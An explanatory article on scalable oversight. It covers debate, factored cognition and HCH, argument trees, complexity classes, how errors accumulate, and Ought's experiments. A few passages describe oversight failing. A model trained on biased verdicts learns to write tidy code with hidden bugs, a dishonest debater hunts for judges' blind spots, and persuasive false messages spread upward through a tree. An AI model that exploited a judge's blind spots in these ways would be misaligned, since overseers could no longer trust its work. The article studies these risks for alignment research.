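# Factored cognition and debate: how a limited judge can supervise exponentially large argument trees

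## Supervising answers that the judge cannot check

Factored cognition and debate are two proposals for judging answers that are too long or too difficult for any one person to check. They come from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want. Their theory comes from computational complexity, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites two definitions of the term. One is making a limited amount of human oversight suffice to train a model, and the other is supervising systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires.

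### Doing, checking, and neither

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which introduced debate as a way to train AI systems, sorts tasks by what a human supervisor can do. People can perform some tasks themselves, such as labelling an image or steering a robot gripper onto a block, and a model can learn these by imitation. Other tasks are too hard for people to perform, but they can still judge the results. Few people could work out the motor commands that make a simulated robot do a backflip, but anyone watching two attempts can say which looked more like a backflip, and a model can learn from many such judgments. In the third group of tasks, a person can neither produce the answer nor tell whether a proposed answer is right, because the behaviour may be too hard to follow without help or the answer may contain a flaw too subtle to notice.

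Software has examples of all of these. A reviewer who approves a one-line fix could have written it. The same reviewer might never have invented a clever compression routine, but can run it and check that the file comes out smaller and unpacks to the original. A model might also submit a pull request (a bundle of proposed changes to a shared code base) that runs to tens of thousands of lines. The reviewer could not have written it in any reasonable time and cannot read it closely enough to vouch for it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses a large pull request as an example of work that humans would have to supervise without fully understanding it.

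A stronger model would not fix this, because the training procedure only has access to the judge's verdicts, not to whether the code is correct. The model produces two versions of the pull request, a judge picks the one it prefers, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make work resembling that version more likely. This happens many thousands of times. Because human time is expensive, a second model usually learns to predict the judge's choices and replaces the judge for most comparisons. If reviewers regularly prefer tidy code with a hidden bug to untidy code that works, the model learns to write tidy code with hidden bugs, and it learns this faster with more computing power.

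Random mistakes by the judge do less harm than systematic ones because they tend to cancel out over many verdicts. If every reviewer misses a certain kind of bug, for example, that kind survives. For this reason, Irving and colleagues give the models unlimited computing power in their theory and treat the supervision signal as the only limit. This is a large idealisation, which later theory has to partly relax, but it isolates the question of what a weak judge's verdicts can supervise.

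Some modest measures can make the judge less weak. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) mentions choosing and training judges carefully, building review tools that require the model to point to its important decisions, and using structured group deliberation. All of these should help with a pull request. But a model can produce code much faster than a person can read it, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports no known literature on scaling human oversight to large volumes of AI output such as code and experiments.

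Another remedy is to train a second model, a critic, to find flaws in the first model's code, so that the reviewer only has to check the alleged flaw. Sometimes this is enough, but the allegation can also be hard to assess. For example, if the critic claims that a function returns the wrong value and the first model replies that the critic has misread the function, the reviewer may not be able to tell which is right without going a level deeper into the argument. Irving and colleagues point out that flaws can themselves have flaws, which can have further flaws in turn.

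### Argument trees

If the full case for merging the pull request were written out, the top claim would be that the change does what its description promises. That claim rests on sub-claims, perhaps one for each component the change touches. Those rest on sub-claims about particular functions, which in turn rest on sub-claims about single steps inside a function. A claim near the bottom might be "the production servers run this version of the library", which the reviewer can look up in a minute.

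This structure is an argument tree. Its root is the claim at the top, and its leaves are the claims at the bottom, each small enough for the judge to check directly. The width, q, is the number of sub-claims under each claim, and the depth, d, is the number of levels from the root down to the leaves. There are q claims one level down and q × q two levels down, so the tree has q^d leaves. Real arguments are less regular, with twelve sub-claims under one claim and two under another, but the formula shows how fast they grow.

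An argument tree with a width of 10 and a depth of 10 has 10^10, or ten billion, leaves. At a minute per leaf, a reviewer working without a break would need about 19,000 years to read them all. But the path from the root to any one leaf is only ten steps long, so a reader who looks at all ten sub-claims at every step reads a hundred statements, which takes an afternoon. Most of the hope in this subject comes from how much less there is to read along one path than in the whole tree.

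Narrow trees also become enormous if they are deep. A series of 100 two-way choices gives 2^100 paths, or about 1.3 × 10^30. A computer that checked a billion paths per second would take about 40 trillion years to finish, roughly three thousand times the age of the universe.

### Polynomial time, P, NP and PSPACE

Complexity theory defines "too large" precisely by how the work grows with the length of the question. Let n be that length in symbols. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes is at most a constant times some fixed power of n, such as n^2 or n^3. Exponential functions such as 2^n grow much faster. At n = 100, n^3 is one million and 2^n is the 1.3 × 10^30 from above. Doubling the length of the question multiplies n^3 by eight but squares 2^n.

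Theorists use polynomial time as a rough definition of "feasible". It is rough because an algorithm that takes n^50 steps qualifies but is useless in practice. The theory of debate also models the human reviewer, or judge, as a polynomial-time algorithm, which can read the whole question and do a limited amount of careful work on it. The complexity classes that follow contain only problems with yes-or-no answers.

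**P** is the class of problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve. One example is deciding whether a program's listed function calls lead from its entry point to a given function. The judge can do this without help by following each call once, marking the functions it visits, and stopping when it finds no new ones.

**NP** is the class of problems where every yes answer has a witness, a short piece of evidence that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. Take the problem of whether some 100-bit input makes the new code crash within a fixed, modest number of steps. The judge cannot try all 2^100 inputs, but if somebody supplies one that crashes the code, the judge can run the code on it and see the crash. That input is the witness. If no such input exists, nothing will pass the check, so a liar cannot convince the judge of a false yes.

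The reviewer of a pull request, however, mostly wants to know that *no* input crashes the code, and the definition of NP guarantees an easily checked proof only when the answer is yes. Proving that something does not exist can be much harder than checking an example. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes one such case. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden, and anyone with the data could add up its length. Proving that no shorter trip existed took until May 2004 and used the equivalent of about 85 years of processing on a single computer.

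A formal proof of correctness would also be a witness, and a computer can check proofs far longer than any person could read. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof, found with Anthropic's models, that runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which software verifies each deduction. Nobody has to read those lines to trust the deductions, but somebody has to check that the formal statement of the theorem means what people take it to mean. Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) makes this point about a batch of AI-written proofs: a person or model may encode the theorem wrongly, and Lean will then verify a different theorem. This check is manageable in mathematics, but it may be most of the problem for a pull request, because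 "does what its users need" has no agreed formal statement.

**PSPACE** is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with an amount of *memory* bounded by a fixed power of n, however long it takes. This allows very long computations, because an algorithm can reuse memory but not time. Suppose that the pull request contains a background service with 100 bits of internal state, which runs with no further input, and we want to know whether it ever enters its failure state. The service may pass through up to 2^100 states before it repeats one. An algorithm can simulate it step by step, keeping only the current state and a count of the steps so far, and stop once the count passes 2^100. This takes little more than 200 bits of memory, but possibly 10^30 steps. The obvious witness would be the full history of the service, which is too long to check, and nobody knows a general way to replace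 such histories with short witnesses.

Argument trees fit the same description. Irving and colleagues' examples of PSPACE problems include recursion over an exponentially large tree of polynomial depth. A clerk with a small notebook could work through the tree of width 10 and depth 10. The clerk checks the first leaf, writes down the result, and moves on to the next. When all ten leaves under a claim have results, the clerk works out the result for that claim, writes it one level up, and erases the ten. The notebook never holds more than ten results for each of ten levels, a hundred in all, though the clerk visits ten billion leaves. The tree that is too large for the reviewer to check therefore takes a great deal of time but hardly any memory.

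### What is known about the three classes

Every problem in P is in NP, since a judge who can find the answer alone can ignore the witness. Every problem in NP is in PSPACE, since an algorithm can try all candidate witnesses one at a time, reusing the same memory for each. So P ⊆ NP ⊆ PSPACE.

Nobody has proved that P is different from NP, or even from PSPACE, although the gap between P and PSPACE looks enormous. *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* (2025) describes P ≠ PSPACE as a widespread belief on which there has been scant progress in decades. The paper makes some progress by proving that any computation of t steps can be carried out in memory of about √(t log t). Complexity theorists already knew that some problems need essentially n units of memory. An algorithm that solved such a problem in n^1.9 steps could be carried out in roughly n^0.95 units, which is too few, so these problems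 must take at least about n^2 steps. Earlier arguments for general models of computation had proved lower bounds of only about n log n steps. Separating P from PSPACE would require ruling out n^3, n^4 and every other fixed power as well.

A proof that P ≠ NP would also show that P ≠ PSPACE, because every problem in NP is also in PSPACE. Specialists disagree about how near such a proof is. In November 2026, after AI laboratories released proofs of a related algebraic conjecture, Aaronson wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that he now felt a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off. A week later, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Lance Fortnow wrote that he did not expect to see one in his lifetime, by human or machine. The separation of P from PSPACE matters to debate because, if the two were equal, a polynomial-time judge could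 in principle solve every PSPACE problem without debaters.

Irving and colleagues match tasks that people can do to P and tasks that people can check to NP, but they stress that this is an analogy. The classes describe how an algorithm's effort grows over all cases, whereas a reviewer is not an algorithm and a pull request is a single case. The analogy still suggests two ways to handle a tree that is too large to read. Factored cognition splits the work among a great many people, each of whom handles one small piece, while debate lets two rivals choose the one path that the judge examines. Factored cognition assumes that the pieces make sense on their own, and debate assumes that the opponent of a false claim can find where it fails. These assumptions need testing outside the theory. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* calls it unclear whether these methods work for research tasks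 that lack crisp criteria of success, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found no documented case of a frontier laboratory using them in production.

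## Factored cognition: a hard question answered by many people who each do a little

Factored cognition means dividing a large thinking task into many small, mostly independent pieces, each done by someone with little context. The term comes from Ought, a non-profit research organisation that wanted to use machine learning for tasks that require thinking and reflection. Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment. A person with 15 minutes and a computer can answer many questions that need a little research, but will make no progress on a question from a branch of physics they have never heard of. The person is then given 100 copies of themselves as assistants. Each assistant also has only 15 minutes, but works so fast that the answer seems to arrive at once. Every assistant then gets 100 assistants of their own, and so on. Ought wanted to know what such an arrangement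 could do, and which tasks, if any, it could not do.

Factored cognition divides work more strictly than companies do, since employees usually know what the product is for and can ask a colleague when a request makes no sense. Ought's *2018 12 31 progress update* (2018) describes small, mostly context-free pieces of work that people can supervise without knowing the big picture. The strictness comes from the need for training data. Training a model to think well requires data on thinking, and the only concrete way Ought knew to get it was to record people deliberating through explicit actions in narrow contexts. A researcher who thinks about something for a month and then has an idea in the shower leaves no record to learn from. Ought's later *Factored Cognition* primer applies the same reasoning to language models: once somebody has written out how a task breaks down, people can supervise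 the steps as well as the final result.

Andreas Stuhlmüller presented the project for Ought in a series of talks in spring 2018. Much of the underlying theory came from Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of debate. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* is, by its own description, mostly a review of his work.

### HCH

The idealised form of factored cognition is called HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". In *Humans Consulting HCH*, first published in January 2016, Christiano (2018) imagines a man called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine perfectly imitates how Hugh would answer each question if he had the machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano thought this was the best precise specification anyone had of a person's "enlightened judgment", though he added that it had plenty of problems.

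The definition fits into one equation. Write H(Q, A) for the answer that Hugh gives to question Q when he can put further questions to a machine A. HCH is a machine A for which

A(Q) = H(Q, A) for every question Q.

A appears on both sides, so the equation may have one solution or many, depending on what Hugh does. If he passes every question to the machine unchanged, the equation becomes A(Q) = A(Q), which any machine satisfies. In the comments on the post, a reader called cousin_it proposed a more harmful solution, an answer that brainwashes whoever reads it into returning the same answer. Christiano agreed that HCH has no unique definition if the chain of questions can go on forever, and said that ruling out the bad solutions would take work.

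There are two ways to make the chain end. Another commenter, Vaniver, suggested that Hugh should answer whatever he can and split only what is too complicated, perhaps attaching a number that records how finely he has already split the question. If every sub-question is smaller than its parent, by some measure that cannot shrink forever, the chain stops and exactly one A satisfies the equation. The other way is to fix the number of levels in advance. Let A₀ be Hugh working alone, A₁ be Hugh with access to A₀, A₂ be Hugh with access to A₁, and so on, so that A_d has d levels of assistants below the person at the top. Ought uses a budget of calls instead of a fixed depth. Whoever asks a sub-question sets how much of the remaining budget it may use, and the answer comes back with the amount used. HCH is the limiting case with an unlimited budget.

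Christiano's definition doesn't specify how long each person gets, so HCH is a family of arrangements, one for each choice of person and time limit. Ought's version gives each person 15 minutes, while others give an hour or a day. The clock has to stop while a person waits for answers, or the whole tree would have to finish within the 15 minutes of the person at the top. This is easy to assume of imaginary copies but awkward with real people, who keep thinking while they wait. Ought considered several fixes and preferred to stop the clock and give the task to a fresh worker when the answer arrives. The new worker has only the previous worker's notes, so any thoughts the previous worker didn't write down are lost.

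The basic version of HCH allows only two kinds of message, questions sent down and answers sent back up. Assistants working on related questions never talk to each other. This setup fails even on simple jobs such as sorting a list of a million items, because nobody could read the whole list to pass it on. Ought's solution is the pointer, a label such as #1 that stands for a piece of data. A person can open a pointer to see part of the data, or pass it on unopened. In an extended version called strong HCH, people can also send follow-up questions to an assistant they have already consulted.

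### One question through three levels

Suppose a pull request rewrites an online shop's payment code, and the question is whether the shop could now charge a customer twice for one order. The pointer #1 stands for the code, which is far too long to read in 15 minutes. The table follows one path down the tree.

| Person | Sees | Asks | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | "Can the code in #1 charge a customer twice for one order?" | (a) "Which functions in #1 send charges?" (b) "Can `checkout` in #1 send two charges for one order?" (c) "Can `retry` in #1 send a charge for a paid order?" | "Yes, if a retry runs within a few seconds of a successful payment." |
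| Second level | Question (c), and the 60 lines of `retry` | "Does `is_paid` in #1 return true for every paid order?" | "Yes. It relies on `is_paid`, which can be wrong for a few seconds after a payment." |
| Third level | The question about `is_paid`, and its eight lines | Nothing | "No. It reads a copy of the database that can be a few seconds out of date." |

The person at the third level does not know that anyone is worried about double charges. The person at the top never opens `is_paid`, and combines the answers using the rule that the code is safe only if every function that sends charges is safe. This rule is an aggregator, in this case an AND, so one unsafe function is enough to show that the code is unsafe.

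The result also depends on how the second person worded the question. They could naturally have asked, "Does `is_paid` look up whether the customer has paid?", and the correct answer is yes. The bug would then have gone unnoticed even though everybody answered correctly.

In Ought's thought experiment, each person has 100 assistants, down to three levels, which makes a tree of 1 + 100 + 10,000 + 1,000,000 = 1,010,101 people. At 15 minutes each, they work about 252,500 hours in total, or roughly 126 years of full-time work at 2,000 hours a year. If everyone could send out all their sub-questions at once, the job would take about an hour, because the longest chain would contain four people. It takes longer if some questions depend on the answers to others, as (b) and (c) above depend on (a).

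In the comments on HCH, cousin_it asked about a tree with ten levels in which each person has a day and can ask ten questions. The tree contains 1,111,111,111 people, who together work for about three million years. Christiano guessed that this tree, given pointers, was roughly capable of getting from no calculus to general relativity, but added that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. No experiment backs the guess. Much of the work would be repeated, because someone who needs a lemma cannot see that people in a thousand other branches have already proved it, and nobody in the tree would have studied anything for longer than a day.

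### The intuitive case in five premises

The case for expecting such a tree to answer hard questions has five premises:

1. Every hard question has a decomposition into easier sub-questions whose answers settle it. So does each sub-question, down to leaves that a person can answer unaided.
2. The people in the tree can find this decomposition.
3. Each sub-question fits into a small context, together with everything needed to understand it.
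4. The person who asked the sub-questions can combine the answers without losing anything that matters.
5. Errors do not pile up on the way to the top.

If all of these hold, the answer at the root is right. The leaf answers are right, and a person who asks good sub-questions, gets right answers and combines them properly also has a right answer. The same reasoning applies at each level up to the root.

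The first premise is easy to defend for any question that some computer program can answer. Ought points out that recursion with pointers is computationally universal. Each person could carry out one step of a simple computer, reading one symbol and writing another, and together they could run any program. This decomposition is useful only if somebody already has the program. For questions with no known program, such as what to do about a pull request that works as described but might annoy its users, the premise is a conjecture.

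Theoretical work on debate usually avoids the issue by restricting itself to problems that do decompose. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) considers yes-or-no problems, each written as a string of n bits. A one-step aggregator of width q takes the problem, q sub-problems and q one-bit answers, and must return the right answer to the problem whenever the q answers are right. This definition includes both the small contexts of premise 3 and the lossless combination of premise 4, because every sub-problem is also n bits long and the aggregator needs only a one-bit answer to each. The people in the payment example could return more than one bit. The third-level person gave a reason along with the "no", and without that reason the person at the top could not have said when the double charge happens.

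The definition of an aggregator does not specify where the sub-problems come from. In HCH, people have to think of them, and Ought notes that a bad decomposition high in the tree can spoil the whole answer. A person can ask one assistant how to approach the question and then ask another to carry out that approach, but the first assistant faces much the same difficulty. Most objections to factored cognition, and most attempts to test it, concern the premise that people can find good decompositions and the premise about small contexts.

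### How errors pile up

Premise 5 is the one we can test with simple arithmetic. Suppose each of the N leaf answers has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and the aggregator needs all of them to be right. The chance that they are all right is 0.999^N.

- For 1,000 leaves, it is 0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.368, or about 37 per cent.
- For 10,000 leaves, it is 0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.000045, or about 1 in 22,000.

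So even people who are right 99.9 per cent of the time would almost never get through a tree of 10,000 leaves without a mistake. With an AND, these mistakes mostly cause true claims to be rejected, because one wrongly rejected leaf is enough to reject the whole claim. A tree of this size would reject nearly every true claim, so a rejection would be very weak evidence that a claim is false. For a 99 per cent chance that all 10,000 leaves are right, the error rate per leaf would have to be about 1 in a million. For a tree with width and depth 10, which has ten billion leaves, it would have to be about 1 in a trillion.

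Ought recognised this problem and wrote that such a scheme has to amplify reliability along with capability. The obvious way is to ask several people the same question. If three people answer each leaf and the majority decides, the leaf is wrong only when at least two of them err. If each person errs with probability p, the probability that at least two err is 3p² − 2p³, or about 3 in a million for p = 0.001.

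| People per leaf | Error per leaf | All of 1,000 leaves right | All of 10,000 leaves right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 0.0045% |
| 3 | about 3 in 1,000,000 | 99.7% | 97.0% |
| 5 | about 1 in 100,000,000 | 99.999% | 99.99% |

This is a large improvement for three times the work. With nine people per leaf, even the tree with ten billion leaves would be entirely right about 99.9 per cent of the time.

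But the calculation assumes that voters make mistakes independently. Suppose that one leaf in 10,000 contains a trap that everybody falls into, such as a technical word that looks like an everyday one. These traps account for only a tenth of the original error rate, but extra voters can't correct them. The chance that a tree of 10,000 leaves contains no such trap is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37 per cent, so no number of voters can raise the tree's chance of being right above that. Copies of one person, as in HCH, would be especially bad voters, because they share all of that person's blind spots. A dishonest debater would make things worse still by searching for the traps.

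Majority voting can also replace the AND when the question allows it. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* has an example in which the sub-claims are the published papers in some area, and the aggregator checks whether most of them support the original claim. If 1,001 papers all support it and readers misjudge each one with probability 1 in 1,000, more than 500 papers would have to be misjudged to change the verdict, and the chance of this is below 1 in 10^1,200. If 501 papers support the claim and 500 do not, the same readers reach the wrong verdict about 27 per cent of the time, because a single mistake can change the result. The chance of a wrong verdict therefore depends on how much of the argument rests on any one leaf, as well as on the readers' error rate.

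### The existence hypothesis and the finding hypothesis

"The factored cognition hypothesis" may refer to either of two claims. *Preface to the Sequence on Factored Cognition* (Harth, 2020) introduces a series of posts that distinguishes between them and studies factored cognition theoretically, as a complement to Ought's experiments.

The **existence hypothesis** is that every question has an argument tree for the right answer in which the judge can verify every leaf. In Harth's version, one of the sub-claims is that the others together imply their parent, so an opponent can challenge a step's logic in the same way as its facts.

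The **finding hypothesis** is that HCH returns the right answer to every question. For this to hold, a good tree must exist, and people who do not yet know the answer must come up with the right sub-questions at every level in the time they have.

The number 2^67 − 1 shows the difference. It has 21 digits and is not prime, because it equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. Anyone who can do long multiplication can check this in a few minutes by splitting the multiplication into small products and adding them up. The tree for "this number is not prime" is therefore tiny, but a person who doesn't know the factors cannot write down its first line.

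In a toy model, a question has a million possible decompositions, only one of which leads to sub-questions people can handle, and a person has time to look at 100 chosen at random. The existence hypothesis holds for this question because a good decomposition exists, but the person has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it. If a path through the tree needs three such finds in a row, the chance falls to 1 in a trillion.

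The finding hypothesis is stronger than the existence hypothesis because it also requires a successful search. When HCH reaches the right answer by sound steps, the record of its questions and answers is itself a checkable tree. But the toy model shows that a checkable tree can exist without HCH finding it, unless something gives each person the right decomposition. HCH has nobody to do this, but in the idealised theory of debate, Alice does. She makes and defends the claim, and she has unlimited computing power, so she can search every possible tree before she speaks. The judge only has to follow her argument.

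People disagree about how far a large number of assistants can make up for the lack of one person with insight. To factor 2^67 − 1 without any insight, the person at the top could divide up the roughly six billion odd numbers below its square root. If each person has 100 assistants, five levels are enough to give every candidate to a different person, and one of them will find a number that divides with no remainder. A number twice as long would need about ten levels, so this kind of brute force adds few levels but a very large number of people. If each person in a tree of width 10 and depth 10 had to try 100 decompositions at every step, the tree would grow from 10^10 leaves to 10^30. Some supporters do not find this absurd, because they hope to train a model to imitate the tree so that nobody has to build it.

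Division is an easy case, though, because anyone can tell whether the remainder is zero. A search through arguments relies on people to recognise the good one. If they wrongly accept one bad argument in a million, then in a search through six billion candidates they will accept about 6,000 bad arguments and perhaps one good one.

A textbook proof that a student can follow line by line supports the existence hypothesis for that theorem, but it is little evidence that a crowd of strangers with 15 minutes each would have come up with the proof. If such a crowd fails, that counts against the finding hypothesis, but a good tree may still exist for a debater to present.

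## Can hard questions be split? Objections and experiments

Few people dispute that some hard questions have arguments that strangers could check piece by piece. People disagree about how common such questions are, and whether strangers with 15 minutes each could come up with the pieces themselves.

### Holding the whole problem at once

One objection is that understanding a problem requires having all of it in one mind. In the payment code, `is_paid` reads a copy of the database that can be a few seconds out of date. A person asked how to fix `is_paid` would probably suggest reading the main database. Someone else in the tree may know that the main database is already overloaded. A third person may know that customers don't mind if a failed payment takes a minute to go through, in which case the best fix is to delay the retries and leave `is_paid` alone. An engineer who knew all three facts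 would see this quickly, but in the tree each person knows only one of them and doesn't know that it matters to the others. Engineers on real projects spend much of their time explaining things to each other for this reason, and they end up sharing much of their understanding of the whole project.

The usual reply is that nobody holds a whole problem in mind. Harth, whose series of posts separated the existence hypothesis from the finding hypothesis, conjectured that ordinary thinking is already factored. Most people cannot see the answer to 12 × 17 at once. They think of an easier problem, 10 × 17, then another, 2 × 17, and then the sum 170 + 34. We can't inspect how each of these steps comes to mind. An engineer who "has the payment system in her head" likewise attends to a few parts at a time and recalls the others when she needs them.

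Harth thinks the tree differs from the engineer in how often each can alternate between asking and answering, not in splitting as such. The engineer asks herself a question, answers it, and uses the answer to choose the next one, many thousands of times over a project. A person in HCH, the idealised tree of assistants, might do this twenty times in the 15 minutes allowed, although the assistants' answers are much better than any the engineer could give herself in a few seconds.

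Harth has a toy model for this trade-off. Suppose each answer raises a person's understanding by a fixed fraction c, because people who understand more ask better questions. After t answers, understanding has grown by a factor of (1 + c)^t. Someone in the tree who gets 20 answers that each add 10 per cent ends up with 1.1^20, or about 6.7 times their starting understanding. If a lone thinker's quick answers each add a thousandth as much, or 0.01 per cent, the lone thinker catches up after about 19,000 questions. At one question a minute, that takes about 40 eight-hour days, and the lone thinker can then continue for years.

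I would not put much weight on the numbers, since nobody has measured c and real progress comes in jumps.

The model explains why a tree of very short contributions could stall on a problem that one patient person would solve. Harth tentatively concluded that HCH would not be superintelligent unless it resorted to brute force.

### Finding the right questions

If good questions depend on earlier answers, working out how to split the problem may take most of the effort. The person at the top of the payment example could not ask about `retry` before learning that it sends charges. In research, the useful question in the third week often depends on a surprising finding from the second.

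Supporters of factored cognition suggest asking the assistants which sub-questions to ask, which helps at the start. Later, the request becomes "How should I go on, given everything I have found so far?", and somebody has to write out those findings for a stranger who has 15 minutes to absorb them. The experience of being stuck on a proof also counts against the suggestion, because people who are stuck usually have no promising sub-question to work on. If a modest, fixed effort always produced one, nobody would stay stuck for long.

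Some supporters make a narrower claim: overseeing an AI system only requires that questions about how good a proposed action is split well. The model has already designed the payment code, so the people in the tree only have to assess it. On this view, it is enough for a large team of non-experts to match an expert. They don't have to reproduce what one person would conclude after thinking for a thousand years, although people often describe HCH that way.

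This narrower claim is more plausible, but it is still a strong one. Judging an unusual design can take as much insight as inventing it, and every sub-question of the assessment has to split as well. If 99 per cent of sub-questions split cleanly, failures are independent, and an assessment needs 200 sub-questions to split, the chance that all of them do is 0.99^200, or about 13 per cent. In debate, Alice supplies the decomposition, but she must express it in terms the judge understands.

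### Skill that does not fit in a message

An experienced reviewer may read 60 lines of code and sense that they will fail when two customers pay at once, before she can say why. She learned to do this from years of examples, and nobody can learn it in 15 minutes. People lower in a tree can't pass such a skill upwards either. If they work for 1,000 hours in total, the person above them receives a few paragraphs and none of the practice. Those paragraphs may also omit the most important finding, because the person who wrote them was answering a narrower question and didn't know what the people at the top cared about.

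The easiest remedy is to choose a more skilled person, such as the experienced reviewer, and assign a copy of them to every position in the tree. This works when some human already has the necessary skill, but not when a question requires a new one.

A second reply is that following an argument takes less skill than finding it. In a proof about eigenvalues, a topic in university algebra, one step may be the identity λ² + λ + 1 = (λ + ½)² + ¾. Anyone who remembers school algebra can check it without knowing what an eigenvalue is. Other steps require knowing the technical terms, so the judge has to learn something, but much less than the author of the proof knew.

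Other supporters accept that a tree will be less capable than a single system that thinks for a month, but think the loss may be worth it. Each worker in the tree attends only to their own question, and every message is in plain language that an overseer can read. The single system guarantees neither. But the size of the loss matters, because companies will be tempted to use the single system if it is far more capable.

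### Organisations as evidence

Companies have long divided mental work among people, and critics of factored cognition think the record is discouraging. A designer who knows what customers want and a programmer who knows the code often produce a worse product together than one person with both kinds of knowledge would. The same is true of a business owner and a lawyer drafting a contract. Firms would pay well for a general solution, but nobody has sold them one. Bad faith explains only part of the problem, since even start-ups of about twenty people who get on well and want the same thing have trouble coordinating.

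Supporters point out that a tree of copies differs from a company. Copies have the same goals and vocabulary, and once they have found a good way to divide problems, all of them can use it with no extra effort, whereas every new employee of a company has to learn the procedure. Companies also achieve things that individuals can't, partly by dividing the work. The critics accept this for production lines and for markets in interchangeable parts, but in those cases somebody has already found a good division and the workers only have to follow it.

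Large trees may also be more likely to pass mistaken arguments to the top. Suppose a person near the bottom ignores the assigned question and writes, "Whoever is at the top urgently needs to know this", followed by a persuasive but mistaken argument. Readers who find it convincing forward it. In a tree with a million people, even one such message per 10,000 people makes a hundred, and the ones that reach the top are those that readers were most willing to forward, whether or not they are true. This can happen without bad intentions, and majority voting cannot remove this kind of systematic error.

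An HCH tree with 100 levels and two sub-questions per person would have about 2^100 members, and supporters argue that no company or experiment comes close enough in size to refute claims about it. They are right that a handful of strangers failing at a puzzle doesn't test such a tree, but by the same reasoning small successes are weak evidence too. Organisations also generally get harder to coordinate as they grow, and anyone who expects this to reverse at some enormous size needs to explain why.

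### Ought's experiments with people

Ought tried two ways of dividing work in late 2018. In the first, called Relay, programmers took turns on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of problems that need both mathematics and code. Each player worked for ten minutes, left notes and code in shared documents, and handed over to the next. By the end of the year Ought had signed up 98 users, who made 281 attempts on 40 problems in about 47 hours and solved four of the problems.

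The failures are hard to interpret. The average problem received seven turns, or 70 minutes of work, and a single player might have needed between 20 and 90 minutes, so some teams had hardly more time than one person would have wanted. Some players could not have solved the problems alone either, and Ought did not run a matched group of people working alone. Relay also did not require anyone to split the problem. Each player saw the whole problem and whatever the previous players had left behind.

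The problems players had during their turns are more informative. Some spent their whole turn reading ten pages of notes. But others found a clear request, such as one for a fast test for prime numbers, and could write the code without understanding the rest of the puzzle. The longest relay had 41 players and failed, probably in part because of one wrong line of code that nobody found in ten minutes. Before the first game, one researcher somewhat sympathetic to factored cognition had guessed that a five-hour puzzle would take more than 250 hours of relay work, or 1,500 players.

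Ought's other trial used Mosaic, a web app that makes users organize their work as a tree of questions and answers. In seven one-hour sessions, groups of seven to ten people worked mostly on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test. They generally had 90 seconds per workspace. A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took a group at least one to two hours, so the groups finished only a few. Ought was confident that they could learn to solve such questions reliably with more practice and time, and judged factored cognition "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It also concluded that limiting the number of characters people could read and write would work better than limiting their time. Still, dividing a short passage among several readers made the work at least six times slower and added nothing that a single reader lacked.

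A later experiment separated checking an argument from finding one. Ought (2020) had an expert read a film review and write a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The expert then built a small argument tree for the claim, with sub-claims and supporting quotations. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step. Participants who had not read the review each saw one step and estimated how likely its claim was to be true, given the evidence shown. At least four people judged every step. The aggregator was an AND, so the original claim passed only if every step passed.

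The analysis covered 49 reviews and 2,722 judgments. Without seeing an argument, participants could not tell true claims from false ones. The table gives the results for the settings that accepted the most true claims while keeping more than 80 per cent of accepted claims true.

| Depth of tree | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (claim alone) | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
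| 1 (claim and quotations) | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| 2 (claim, sub-claims and quotations) | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Rejecting every claim would have scored 51 per cent, so the deeper trees carried some information. But Ought chose the settings separately for each depth after seeing the data. Accuracy at depth 2 fell to 59 per cent under another reasonable setting and to 55 per cent under a third. The difference between depths 1 and 2 is a couple of claims, which could easily be chance, and some judges at depth 2 had more text to read.

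The low acceptance rate for true claims is a small example of how errors accumulate under an AND, when every step must pass. The trees at depth 2 had 4.2 steps on average. If the steps were independent, judges who passed 81 per cent of sound steps would accept about 42 per cent of true claims, which matches the observed rate. With 100 steps, they would accept a true claim about once in a billion tries.

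Some false claims passed because the meaning of a quotation depended on the rest of the review. One claim was that a film was about a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called them "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats", which sounds like teenagers. The full review made it clear that they were immature adults, one of them a college graduate, but no single short quotation did. The second expert could reply only with quotations, not explanations. This is a small example of the objection about holding everything at once, though a rebuttal in the expert's own words might have corrected the mistake.

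Judges also often failed to notice that evidence was missing, and experts made mistakes when they built the trees. Ought's staff wrote the claims and the arguments, and picked claims that suited a tree of depth 2. Someone who had read the whole review always supplied the decomposition, so the experiment is relevant to the existence hypothesis and to debate, but it did not test whether people with little context could have found the arguments.

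### Splitting by language models

Language models make much larger trials practical because nobody has to recruit a thousand volunteers. In 2021 OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise whole books. The procedure cut a book into passages, the model summarised each passage, and it then summarised the summaries until only one was left. A person could judge one summary without reading the book. The final summaries were mostly sensible, but few were as good as summaries written by people. The researchers fixed the decomposition in advance, and it suits books whose important details look important when they first appear.

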